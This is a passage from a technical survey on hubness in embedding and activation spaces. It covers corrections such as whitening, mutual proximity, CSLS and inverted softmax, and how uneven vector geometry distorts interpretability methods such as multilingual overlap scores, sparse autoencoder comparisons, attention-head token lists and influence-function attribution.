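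When the queries and the pool are whitened separately, the choice between PCA and ZCA whitening does matter. PCA whitening would describe a query by its position along the queries' principal directions and a pool vector by its position along the pool's. Corresponding coordinates would then refer to different directions, and the cosine would be meaningless. ZCA whitening avoids this by returning both vectors to the original axes.

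**Regions with different shapes.** A single covariance matrix may also fit no part of the space well. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) models activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as up to 32,000 regions, each with its own mean and its own ten main directions of variation. Some regions cover a single word, such as "National", in different contexts, and others cover a broad theme, such as films.

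Suppose one region has variances of 100 and 0.01 along two axes, and a second region, with the same size and mean, has variances of 0.01 and 100. Together, they have a variance of about 50 along each axis. The combined data already look white, so whitening only rescales both axes equally, and each region remains almost a line.

Whitening each region separately would fix the shapes, but a query and a pool vector from different regions would then be on different scales, so their similarity would be hard to interpret. The regions would also have too little data. Shafran and colleagues used 100 million activations for each model, but with 32,000 regions that is only about 3,100 per region, fewer than Llama's 4,096 coordinates. They avoided this problem by estimating just ten directions per region. They didn't test whether regional corrections improve neighbour lists.

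### Which correction to try first

| Fault seen | Correction to try first | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High average cosine, with hubs similar to the mean query | Centering, with separate means for queries and pool | Removes content that all the sampled inputs share; vectors close to the mean may match by accident |
| Hubs similar to their own neighbours but not to the mean query | Localized centering | Penalises correct labels that have many near-duplicates |
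| One coordinate with a very large variance | Z-scoring | Inflates coordinates that hardly vary |
| A few mixed directions dominate, and their extremes show only frequency or position | Removing those directions | Deletes any content they also carry |
| Very uneven variance over many directions, with at least 100 activations per coordinate | Whitening with a ridge, then cosine | Amplifies noise and shrinks content that varies a lot |
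| Very uneven variance, but few activations | Centering or z-scoring | Leaves dominant mixed directions in place |

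## Correcting the neighbour ranking: mutual proximity and related methods

Another family of corrections adjusts the similarity scores before selecting the closest *k*, without changing the vectors. These methods use the fact, described earlier, that a hub's neighbour relations are one-sided. The adjusted score is high only if the query and the pool vector are each unusually close to the other.

Researchers have tested these methods on classification, translation, sentence similarity and search, but none of those tests involved explanations of activations.

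### Mutual proximity

Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, introduced mutual proximity. For two points *x* and *y* in a dataset of *n* points, it is the share of points *j* that are farther from *x* than *y* is, and also farther from *y* than *x* is:

MP(*x*, *y*) = |{ *j* : *d*(*x*, *j*) > *d*(*x*, *y*) and *d*(*y*, *j*) > *d*(*x*, *y*) }| / *n*

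Counting these points for every pair is slow. A faster version treats the two conditions as independent and multiplies their probabilities:

MP(*x*, *y*) ≈ P(*X* > *d*(*x*, *y*)) · P(*Y* > *d*(*x*, *y*))

Here *X* is the distance from *x* to a random point and *Y* is the distance from *y* to a random point.

Suppose the pool vector closest to a query *q* is a hub, H, but *q* is at the 40th percentile of H's distances. The second-closest vector is A, and *q* is at the 1st percentile of A's distances.

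| Pool vector | Share of points farther from *q* | Share of points farther from the pool vector than *q* is | Mutual proximity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | about 1 | 0.60 | about 0.60 |
| A | about 1 | 0.99 | about **0.99** |

A now ranks first. The exact count gives the same result because nearly every point meets the first condition, so the second determines the score.

This removes the advantage that central points have. In the earlier 300-dimensional example, a pool vector entered a list if its squared distance to the query was below about 476.5. About 0.94% of queries were that close to a fairly central vector, but only 0.018% to a typical one. For a query exactly at the cut-off, the second probability is therefore 0.9906 for the central vector and 0.9998 for the typical one, so the typical one ranks higher. Every pool vector has a second probability above 0.99 for exactly 1% of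 queries, so no vector reaches high values more often than another.

The formulas assume all the points come from one dataset, which causes a problem when image tokens are the queries and text activations are the pool. Image tokens may be farther from every text activation than text activations are from each other. If we compared *q*'s distance from H with H's distances to other text activations, the second probability would then be close to 0 for every pool vector. The right comparison is with H's distances to other image tokens, which requires a stored sample of queries, called a query bank. The version that multiplies two probabilities suits this case because we can estimate the first from the pool and the second from the bank.

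### Local scaling and CSLS

Local scaling is an older method that uses only the closest neighbours of each point. Its similarity score is

LS(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*d*(*x*, *y*)² / (σₓσᵧ))

where σₓ is the distance from *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. A variant called NICDM (the non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure) uses the average distance μₓ to the *k* nearest neighbours, which should be more stable:

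NICDM(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*x*, *y*) / √(μₓμᵧ)

A vector in a crowded region has a small μ, which makes its scaled distances larger. Suppose H is at distance 10 from the query and has μ = 4, while A is at distance 12 and has μ = 9. Dividing by √μ gives 5 for H and 4 for A, so A becomes the nearest. The query's own μ scales every distance by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, adapted this idea to separate sets of queries and pool vectors. Their method is cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

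CSLS(*q*, *r*) = 2 cos(*q*, *r*) − *m*(*q*) − *m*(*r*)

Here *m*(*q*) is the average cosine between the query and its *K* closest pool vectors, and *m*(*r*) is the average cosine between the pool vector and its *K* closest queries. Suppose the query has a cosine of 0.62 with H and 0.58 with A, and the averages are 0.60 for H, 0.40 for A and 0.50 for *q*:

- H scores 2 × 0.62 − 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.14.
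- A scores 2 × 0.58 − 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.26.

A ranks first because H is about as similar to its other close queries as it is to *q*.

*Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that *m*(*q*) can be left out when ranking the candidates for one query. But *m*(*q*) matters when comparing the best scores of different queries. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) makes this kind of comparison to study words that have no equivalent in another language. Flagging activations with no good label in the pool would require *m*(*q*) for the same reason.

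CSLS resembles localized centering, which subtracts a pool vector's average similarity to its closest neighbours in the pool. CSLS uses the closest queries instead, so 20 stored versions of "clocks" don't lower each other's scores. Near copies among the queries can still distort the correction. In LLaVA-1.5, where about 30% of image tokens are nearly identical, the ten queries closest to a pool vector could all be near copies of one background token.

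### Inverted softmax and query banks

Smith and colleagues introduced inverted softmax for translation in 2017. An ordinary softmax turns one query's similarities into probabilities over the pool. Inverted softmax starts from a pool vector *r* and calculates probabilities over the queries:

IS(*q*, *r*) = exp(β *s*(*q*, *r*)) / Σ exp(β *s*(*b*, *r*))

The sum runs over the queries *b* in the bank, *s* is the similarity, and β controls how much the most similar queries dominate the sum. Suppose β = 20 and the bank contains *q* and ten other queries. H has a similarity of 0.62 with *q* and 0.60 with each of the others, so its score is 0.13. A has a similarity of 0.58 with *q* and 0.40 with each of the others, so its score is 0.79.

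Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, show that this amounts to one fixed correction per pool vector. The ranking is the same as for

*s*(*q*, *r*) − (1/β) log Σ exp(β *s*(*b*, *r*))

When β is very large, the second term is close to the highest similarity between *r* and any query in the bank. When β is very small, it is close to the average similarity plus a constant. With vectors of length 1, subtracting that average gives the same ranking as subtracting the mean query from *q* and taking dot products, so inverted softmax with a small β is a form of centering.

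*Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, 2021) puts several of these methods into one scheme. A program compares every pool vector once with a stored bank of queries, then uses the results to correct the scores for each new query. The scheme includes CSLS, inverted softmax and an earlier method by Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni, which ranks each pool vector by how close *q* is to it compared with the bank queries. If *q* is the third-closest query to A and the 400th-closest to H, this method ranks A above H.

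Bogolin and colleagues also propose a more selective version, dynamic inverted softmax. The method first records which pool vectors rank first for at least one query in the bank. It then corrects a new query's scores only if the query's top result is one of those vectors.

Pan and colleagues use Sinkhorn normalisation. They put the values of exp(β *s*) in a table with a row for each query and a column for each pool vector, then rescale the rows and columns in turn until the row totals are all equal and the column totals are all equal. This also leaves one fixed correction per pool vector, because the row factors don't affect the ranking within a row.

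### Tests on classification

Schnitzer and colleagues tested mutual proximity and NICDM on 30 datasets, including text, images, music and biomedical measurements. They classified each item by a vote among its nearest neighbours, so accuracy measures how often neighbours belong to the same category. With *k* = 5, the average k-skewness fell from 2.5 to 0.29 with mutual proximity and to 0.94 with NICDM. The share of neighbour relations that held in both directions rose from 46% to about 70% with either method.

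Accuracy improved mainly where hubs were strong. On the 13 datasets with k-skewness above 1.4, about two-thirds of the comparisons showed a significant gain. On the other 17, only 3 of 68 comparisons did, and no dataset showed a significant loss. The largest gain was on a collection of tweets about musicians, where accuracy rose from 26.6% to 50.8% with mutual proximity and to 53.0% with NICDM.

The corrections also made the remaining hubs more accurate. In nine datasets with strong hubs, 46.3% of hub appearances were in the list of an item from a different category, and mutual proximity reduced this to 35.3%. Former antihubs returned to the lists, and 35.1% of their appearances were in the list of an item from a different category, compared with 28.4% for ordinary points. Bringing back antihubs therefore restores useful neighbours but also adds some poor ones, which in a vocabulary pool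 could include junk tokens.

The same researchers applied mutual proximity to a music website that showed listeners the five songs most similar to the one playing. Among the site's 11,229 songs, the largest hub appeared in 242 lists before the change and 70 after. The share of songs that appeared in at least one list rose from 72.6% to 86.2%.

Feldbauer and Flexer made the broadest comparison, testing twelve methods on 50 datasets. They chose each method's settings to minimise skewness on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another, so the accuracy results don't simply reflect the tuning. Local scaling and mutual proximity consistently reduced skewness and raised accuracy across many kinds of data. Hara and colleagues' method, which subtracts each point's squared distance to a centre, did too. Centering improved both measures only under specific conditions.

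These results are good evidence that correcting for hubs can increase the number of neighbours from the right category. But a category such as "messages about motorcycles" is much broader than the label in an explanation, so two neighbours can share a category even when only one of them describes the activation.

### Sentence embeddings and a problem with identical vectors

*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* tested mutual proximity on sentence embeddings, both alone and after f-norm. F-norm replaces the values in each coordinate with random draws from a normal distribution, keeping their rank order, and then scales every vector to length 1. The table shows results for the combined method on one of the study's four publicly available models, with error measured by nearest-neighbour classification.

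| Collection | k-skewness: before, after | Error: before, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.58, 1.89 | 31.8%, 28.9% |
| AG News | 1.90, 1.57 | 8.1%, 7.9% |
| Yahoo Answers | 2.12, 1.88 | 27.1%, 26.9% |

The other three models showed the same pattern, with clear gains only on 20 Newsgroups, where hubs were strong. In 540 models the researchers trained themselves, the combination reduced error in every case where k-skewness was above 3. They note that f-norm reduces the influence of outlier dimensions, so fewer hubs may not be the only reason for the gains.

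On 20 Newsgroups, mutual proximity alone raised k-skewness in one model from 8.79 to 20.98, although it lowered the Robin Hood index from 0.35 to 0.20. Most neighbour counts became more even, but a few large hubs remained and accounted for most of the skewness.

Those hubs were texts that were empty or contained only spaces. The collection has 268 such texts, and ten of them appeared in more than 100 lists each, both before and after the correction. Ties are a likely cause, because empty texts all produce the same vector and only ten of them fit in a list. Mutual proximity gives identical vectors the same score, so it can't separate them, but F-norm can because it gives equal values different ranks. After the combined correction, every empty text appeared in 4 to 17 lists. Removing exact duplicates from a reference pool before correcting it would be simpler.

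### Tests on translation and search

Conneau and colleagues tested CSLS on word translation. They mapped the word vectors of one language into the space of another, then searched 200,000 candidates for a translation of each of 1,500 words. The table gives the share of words whose top result was a correct translation, with the same mapping used each time.

| Ranking | English to Spanish | English to German | English to Chinese | Average of 12 directions |
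| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 77.4% | 68.4% | 40.6% | 55.0% |
| Inverted softmax | 81.1% | 71.1% | 35.7% | 59.3% |
| CSLS | **81.4%** | **73.5%** | **42.7%** | **60.3%** |

CSLS beat plain cosine in all 12 directions, by between 2.1 and 7.2 percentage points. Results were essentially the same for *K* = 5, 10 and 50. In a harder test with whole sentences, the share of correct top results for English to Italian rose from 42.6% to 66.1%.

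The earlier method of Dinu and colleagues had more mixed results. In figures that Conneau and colleagues reproduce, it scored 38.5% from English to Italian, compared with 33.8% for an older system without the correction. From Italian to English, it scored 24.6%, slightly below the older system's 24.9%.

Later results with CSLS also vary. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* found that CSLS improved word matching with embeddings from recent language models. *ADELT* (2023), which translates code between deep learning libraries, compared CSLS with cosine similarity for matching function names and did not adopt CSLS.

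In search, the choice of query bank matters a great deal. Bogolin and colleagues used written descriptions to search for videos in a collection called MSR-VTT. Without correction, the right video ranked first for 14.9% of descriptions. They then corrected the scores using four different banks of 5,000 descriptions:

| Source of the query bank | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Dynamic inverted softmax |
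| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same collection | 16.8% | **17.1%** | 17.0% |
| A similar collection | 16.5% | 16.4% | **16.7%** |
| Audio descriptions of films | 13.4% | 11.6% | **14.9%** |
| Same collection, chosen to retrieve few different videos | 14.4% | 12.3% | **14.9%** |

With an unsuitable bank, inverted softmax did worse than no correction. The film descriptions retrieved only a small part of the video collection, so they gave little information about which other videos were hubs. In those cases, the dynamic version avoided the harm but gave no benefit.

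Pan and colleagues found a similar dependence with newer models. The table gives the share of captions for which the right picture or video ranked first.

| Correction | Pictures (Flickr30k) | Videos (MSR-VTT) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.8% | 43.9% |
| Inverted softmax, bank of test captions | 66.8% | 46.4% |
| Sinkhorn, bank of test captions | **69.3%** | **49.2%** |
| Inverted softmax, bank of training captions | 65.1% | 44.8% |
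| Sinkhorn, bank of training captions | 66.3% | 44.5% |

The figures for test captions are too optimistic for most uses, because obtaining them requires having all the queries in advance. With training captions, the gains on videos nearly disappear. Pan and colleagues recovered a little of the gain by adding training videos to the pool when estimating the corrections, which raised the Sinkhorn result from 44.5% to 45.2%.

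The structure of these tests also favours the corrections. In a caption test, each picture is the right answer for about the same number of captions, and in a translation test, most words have only a few translations. Forcing the pool vectors to appear equally often therefore moves the results towards the right answers. An explanation pool isn't balanced in this way, because far more photographs contain sky than contain clocks.

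### An iterative version of local scaling

Salvy and colleagues revived a method that earlier researchers had dismissed as too slow for its benefits. The method applies NICDM repeatedly, recalculating the average neighbour distances each time, until they are nearly equal for all points. In their comparison, it reduced hubness more than the other methods on all 17 combinations of dataset and embedding.

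They then adapted the correction to judge whether generated images look realistic, based on their distances to real ones. In DINOv3, an image embedding with strong hubs, the correction made an automatic realism score correlate more strongly with people's mistakes in telling real from generated images. The correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.95 on one image collection and from 0.67 to 0.82 on another. Part of the improvement may come from an extra filter that discards generated images that don't fit among their real neighbours.

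The filter addresses a problem that also affects explanations. A query from computer code can have a high mutual proximity with an image caption just because the other captions suit it even less. An explanation tool could use a similar filter to report that no label fits, though nobody has tested this. With or without a filter, the tool should show the original similarity beside the corrected score.

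### What changes when the list is an explanation

A label that is correct for many queries, such as a prediction hub in LogitLens, can get the same penalty as a nuisance hub. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 image tokens, ten of which show clocks. The label "photo" has a cosine of about 0.60 with all 1,000 tokens, while "clock" has about 0.60 with the ten clock tokens and 0.20 with the rest.

| Label | CSLS penalty *m*(*r*), *K* = 10 | Average cosine over the whole bank | Second probability in mutual proximity, for a clock token |
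| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "photo" | 0.60 | 0.60 | about 0.5 |
| "clock" | 0.60 | 0.20 | at least 0.99 |

Mutual proximity can distinguish the two labels because it uses the whole bank, whereas CSLS can't because it uses only the ten closest queries. But mutual proximity penalises labels that describe very common content. If 30% of the bank shows sky, a sky token is on average at about the 15th percentile of the distances from "sky", which gives a score of only 0.85.

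In a large pool, mutual proximity can rank a vector above the correct label even when thousands of other vectors are closer to *q*. In a pool of 2.5 million vectors, about the size of LatentLens's, the vector that ranks 25,000th by distance still has a first probability of 0.99. If *q* is closer to that vector than any query in the bank is, the vector's mutual proximity is also about 0.99. It would then rank above the correct "sky" label, which is first by distance but scores only 0.85. Such cases needn't be rare, because with a bank of 1,000 queries, each query is the closest one for 2,500 pool vectors on average.

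Applying the correction only to the 50 or 100 pool vectors most similar to the query would prevent such distant vectors from ranking first. But the shortlist has to be longer than the number of hubs. If 160 stored versions of one word are all hubs, they could fill a shortlist of 100, leaving no better vector for the correction to move up.

Two analysts who use different banks can get different explanations of the same activation. Suppose an activation has a cosine of 0.62 with "clock" and 0.58 with "metal". One analyst's bank comes from photographs of streets with many clocks, and the other's from landscapes. The last two columns give 2 cos(*q*, *r*) − *m*(*r*), which ranks labels in the same order as CSLS.

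| Query bank | *m*("clock") | *m*("metal") | Score for "clock" | Score for "metal" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Streets | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.64 | **0.71** |
| Landscapes | 0.35 | 0.45 | **0.89** | 0.71 |

Both analysts calculated correctly. The first list shows how the activation differs from those of other street scenes, and the second shows how it differs from those of landscapes. A reader who sees only the top label can't tell which comparison produced it.

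Researchers can make the results reproducible by fixing one bank, as they would fix the mean in centering, and publishing it with the pool. Exact mutual proximity needs extra care because Schnitzer and colleagues add each new item to the full distance table before scoring it, so queries added together can affect each other's scores.

Salvy and colleagues avoid this by calculating the corrections from the real images alone. For explanations, the corrections could similarly be calculated from the reference pool alone. This approach could work when queries and pool are both text activations. When the queries are image tokens, it may miss the worst hubs, because a text activation can be close to most image tokens without being close to most other text.

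Exact mutual proximity is slow because it compares every point with every other and then counts points for each pair. With 10,000 points, the counting took Feldbauer and Flexer 1,382 seconds on one processor core. The version that assumes distances are independent and normally distributed took 8 seconds, and local scaling took 4. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes free software that includes the exact methods and faster approximations whose running time grows in proportion to the number of points.

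A full table of distances among 2.5 million pool vectors would have about 6 trillion entries and take up 25 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Comparing the pool with a bank of 1,000 queries requires only 2.5 billion similarities, and CSLS or inverted softmax then stores one number per pool vector. The approximate form of mutual proximity stores two, the mean and standard deviation of each vector's distances. Schnitzer and colleagues got similar accuracy when they estimated these from 30 random points, although hubness fell less than with the full calculation.

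## What uneven geometry does to other similarity-based explanations

Several other methods for explaining neural networks compare vectors by cosine or dot product. Researchers use them to judge how much languages share representations, whether a learned feature is reproducible, what an attention head responds to, and which training examples influenced a prediction. Uneven geometry badly distorts the results of some of these methods and hardly affects others.

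### Four scores for how far languages share representations

A multilingual model may represent "dog" and the French "chien" in much the same way, or it may represent the two languages separately. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann compare four scores for how much a model shares representations across languages. They computed the scores for 21 language models from five families, using 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages.

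They also trained each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in other languages. A model that shares representations across languages should do well on this test, although other things also affect the result.

| Score | What it asks | Rank correlation with performance in other languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ILO (interlingual local overlap) | Do a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages? | 0.90 |
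| ANC (average neuron-wise correlation) | Does each coordinate rise and fall together across translations? | 0.84 |
| λ (dominance per token) | Does a token fit another language's distribution better than its own? | 0.52 |
| CKA (centered kernel alignment) | Are sentences that are similar in one language also similar in the other? | 0.14 |

### How λ loses the languages

To calculate λ, one keeps the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, then fits a normal distribution to each language's tokens. λ is the share of tokens that are more likely under another language's distribution than under their own. A high value is supposed to mean that the languages overlap.

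In ten of the 21 models, two components were enough at the layer where λ was highest, although activations in these models have 1,024 to 5,120 coordinates. The procedure keeps at least two components, so even one might have been enough. Holmström and colleagues then trained probes to identify a token's language. At the layers with high λ, a probe that used the two retained components did no better than guessing, while one that used only the discarded directions was right 96–99% of the time. The calculation of λ therefore left out the directions that separate the languages.

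The highest values of λ, 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.89 for SmolLM3-3B, are close to what chance would produce. If the retained components contain nothing about language, the ten distributions are almost identical and a token's own language ranks first about one time in ten, which gives a λ of 0.9.

λ can also fail in the opposite direction. It was 0.03 for both XGLM-4.5B, which is multilingual, and OPT-6.7B, which learned mostly from English. XGLM needed 1,702 components, and the procedure fits each language's distribution to 10,000 tokens and then scores the same tokens. With so many dimensions, each distribution partly memorises its own tokens. For normal data, a token's squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations, would average about 1,700 under its own language's distribution and 2,050 under another's, even if all ten languages were perfectly mixed. λ would then be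 near zero whatever the model had learned.

Average cosine similarity does not reveal either failure. It was 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, even though explaining 98% of the variance required two components in one model and 3,477 in the other.

A few extremely long activations could explain the two-component models. Suppose 1% of activations have a value of 1,000 along one direction, the rest have 0 there, and all the other directions together have a variance of 100. That direction then has a variance of 9,900, or 99% of the total, but it can't help distinguish between the 99% of activations that have 0 there. It would dominate principal component analysis but barely affect the cosines between ordinary tokens.

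### Why the neighbour-based score held up

ILO uses the full activations. It pools 10,000 tokens from each language and finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine. For each language, it then combines two numbers:

- the share of tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages
- the share of the other nine languages that appear in at least one of its tokens' lists

ILO is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, averaged over languages. The second is easy to maximise because one appearance is enough. If the second number is 1, Qwen3-8B's ILO of 0.63 means that about 46% of tokens have neighbours from three or more other languages.

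Subtracting the mean activation changed each model's highest ILO by only 0.003 on average, even though random pairs of activations had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99. This is good evidence that a severe common shift need not distort neighbour lists, and it fits the earlier calculation that a large shift compresses cosines but largely preserves their order. Centering changed the score more for whole-sentence averages, but the sentence-level score still had a correlation of 0.93 with performance in other languages.

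ILO was also the only score whose correlation held under every control. The correlation was 0.84 after controlling for model size and 0.78 without the OPT models, and it remained statistically significant in comparisons within model families. ANC's correlation was not significant within families, so its high overall value may reflect differences between them.

The correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence about explanations than it might seem, because ILO records only which languages the neighbours come from. A token for "dog" could have five foreign neighbours that all mean "table". ILO also can't detect hubs. If the same five tokens, each from a different language, filled every neighbour list, ILO would be about 0.66, as high as for the second-best model in the study. Hubs are unlikely to explain the ranking of models, because ILO correlates so closely with performance, but nobody has counted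 them.

Models in one family share much of their design and training data, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. Holmström and colleagues point out that it contains only about five independent cases. They tested ten well-represented languages and didn't vary the number of neighbours.

They attribute the failure of CKA to the common shift. This is doubtful, because their formula first subtracts the mean of every coordinate, so a shift can't affect the result. Dominant directions are a more likely cause, because CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance.

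### Do two sparse autoencoders learn the same features?

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks each activation into a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. But two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different features, so it is unclear which ones are real.

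Researchers measure agreement between two runs by matching their features by cosine. A shift common to all the features can make the match look better than it is. The problem is worst for archetypal sparse autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 to make features more stable. Each feature in these autoencoders is a weighted average of cluster centres of the activations, so it includes any mean the activations share.

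Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured the average cosine between these cluster centres. Before centering, it was 0.362 in the language model Pythia-160m and 0.298 in the image model DinoV2, which shows a real shift. After centering, it was 0.002 and −0.001. Almost any centred vectors would have an average cosine near zero, as shown earlier, so these values don't support the paper's suggestion that the centres spread evenly once the mean is removed.

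The inflation is also smaller for features that match well than for unrelated ones. If all the centres are equally long and the shift accounts for 0.36 of their squared length, two centres whose centred cosine is *c* have an uncentred cosine of 0.36 + 0.64*c*. The cosine rises from 0 to 0.36 for unrelated centres, but only from 0.80 to 0.87 for a well-matched pair. Equivalently, the shift multiplies every cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) by 0.64.

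In the public code for archetypal autoencoders, both runs start from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. This turned out to be a bigger problem than the shift. Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations and then varied the starting point. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched features; lower values mean more agreement.

| Autoencoder | DinoV2 | Pythia-160m |
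| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, different random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, same start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Standard, same start | **0.068** | **0.112** |

A standard autoencoder that starts from the cluster centres learns more consistent dictionaries across training runs than an archetypal one does. In a separate experiment on Pythia, both kinds started from different random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the distance between the learned dictionaries was about 0.17 for the standard version and 0.35 for the archetypal one. The reported stability therefore came mainly from the shared starting point. The evidence covers one layer of one small language model and images from a single class (rabbits), with no search over training settings.

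Brzozowski and Chung also object to z-scoring, arguing that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so dividing each one by its own standard deviation has no geometric justification. This is reasonable in principle, but in practice outlier dimensions line up with single coordinates, so the coordinates are less interchangeable than they assume.

### Reading attention heads through their top tokens

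Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between token positions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and each reads and writes through 64 of the activation space's 768 dimensions. One way to guess what a head deals with is to find the vocabulary tokens whose unembedding vectors lie mostly within its part of the space.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, score token *t* for a head by the length of a projection:

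score = | *P* (*e*ₜ − *ē*) / |*e*ₜ − *ē*| |

Here *e*ₜ is the token's unembedding vector, *ē* is the mean of all the unembedding vectors, and *P* projects a vector onto the head's part of the space. A token scores 1 if its centred vector lies entirely within that part.

Without scaling to length 1, long token vectors would have an advantage for every head. The rank correlation between a token's vector length and its projected length was 0.73 on average with raw vectors, 0.61 after centering alone, and −0.15 after both centering and scaling. Many of the longest vectors belong to rare tokens, including under-trained ones such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", so without scaling these tokens could have become hubs across the heads.

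Centering matters here because the unembedding vectors share an offset. Their average cosine with the mean vector was 0.518. If the vectors all had the same length, random pairs would have an average cosine of about 0.27, which is a moderate shift. The researchers centered the vectors because this preserved a quantity related to how often the model predicts each token, whereas scaling alone almost destroyed it. That is a reason to prefer centering to scaling alone, but it doesn't show that the resulting tokens describe the heads correctly.

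Some of the resulting lists look sensible. One head's top tokens are personal pronouns, another's are punctuation marks, and a third's are mostly about politics. Heads in early layers were harder to interpret. The tokens that the heads promoted on ordinary web text had no clear interpretation, so it remains unknown whether the "politics" head makes political words more likely.

A few strong directions can also dominate comparisons between two heads' weights, because the usual measure, the Composition Score, counts a direction more when the weights along it are large. Yamagiwa and colleagues propose the Projection Kernel, which counts every direction in a head's part of the space equally. They tested both measures by checking whether the most similar pairs involved 36 heads with known roles in a sentence-completion task. The Projection Kernel scored 0.395 on average and the Composition Score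 0.265, while a random ranking would score about 0.25. The Projection Kernel also did better in two other models. All three models have fewer than a billion parameters.

Under the Projection Kernel, a head in GPT-2's fifth layer was also a hub, overlapping strongly with many other heads. This head often attends to the current position, which would let it pass information on unchanged, so the hub may reflect a real function. This explanation is tentative because the head put only about 36% of its attention on the current position, compared with 97% for the clearest example of this type.

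### Why the same training examples explain everything

Another kind of explanation names the training examples that most affected a prediction. Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining the model. They use the gradient of the loss for each example, which describes how changing each parameter of the model would change its error on that example. The influence of training example *i* on a test case is

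*g*ₜₑₛₜ · *H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ

where *g*ₜₑₛₜ and *g*ᵢ are the two gradients and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula is a dot product, so it favours examples for which *H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ is long. An example 20 times as long as a perfect match will outrank it with any cosine above 0.05.

Long gradients usually come from examples that the model gets badly wrong, which are often mislabelled or unusual. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often such examples recur. They listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. The lists had 50,000 entries in total but contained only 4,869 different images. Lists drawn at random from the 50,000 training images would contain about 31,600 different ones.

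The RelatIF correction divides each influence by the size of the example's overall effect on the model. One version divides by the length of *H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ, which turns the dot product into a cosine. The number of different images in the lists rose to 26,430, not far below the random level. The selected images were also more typical, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.93 instead of 0.51.

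The recurring examples really were influential, however. When Barshan and colleagues retrained a digit classifier without the most influential example, its parameters changed about ten times as much as when they removed the example chosen by RelatIF. An outlier can have a large effect on many predictions, much as "the" can be a likely next token in many contexts. Such an example is useful to someone looking for labelling errors, but it explains little about why the model gave a particular answer, because it also comes back for thousands of others.

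### Comparing training examples by cosine

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested influence functions and simpler similarity measures on images, text and tables. The first test checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model predicted. For the second, the researchers randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input being explained.

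| Measure | Same class | Same original class after merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence function | 37% | 31% |
| RelatIF | 78% | 66% |
| Dot product of gradients | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine of gradients | **99.6%** | **75%** |
| Dot product of last-layer activations | 58% | 28% |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | 89% | 64% |
| Euclidean distance of last-layer activations | 88% | 63% |

Cosine beat the dot product in each pair by a wide margin. Hanawa and colleagues examined the failures on CIFAR10 and found that influence functions and gradient dot products kept selecting a few training images with extremely long gradients, whatever the class of the test image. This is direct evidence from an explanation method that unequal lengths create nuisance hubs and that scaling removes them.

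The near-perfect score for gradient cosine is less impressive given that a gradient depends on the example's label. In a simple linear classifier, the gradient cosine is the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two prediction errors. The second factor can't be negative when the labels match but can be when they differ, which helps gradient cosine pass the first test. The second test is fairer because the labels don't contain the distinction being tested. On that test, gradient cosine scored 11 percentage points higher than activation cosine. Neither test measures whether the example affected the prediction.

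### Recent work on language models

Unequal lengths may be a bigger problem in language models. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) examines schemes that pay for training data according to top-*k* influence lists. According to earlier work it cites, outlying texts with large gradients can dominate influence scores, because a text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Under a top-*k* scheme, the owner of a hub could be paid for a large share of the model's answers. The paper also cites evidence that influence scores vary considerably between training runs, so a list from one run may not be repeatable even without hubs.

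Researchers now often scale gradients to length 1 or adjust them as the Adam optimiser would. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats raw, scaled and adjusted gradients as different vector representations of the same example, which shows how closely gradient-based attribution methods resemble a nearest-neighbour search.

Scaling doesn't help when a few directions reflect something superficial. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured text. They compared the gradients by cosine similarity in eight language models. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same kind of answer had a similarity of about 0.4, while those from the same benchmark with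 different kinds of answer had about 0.

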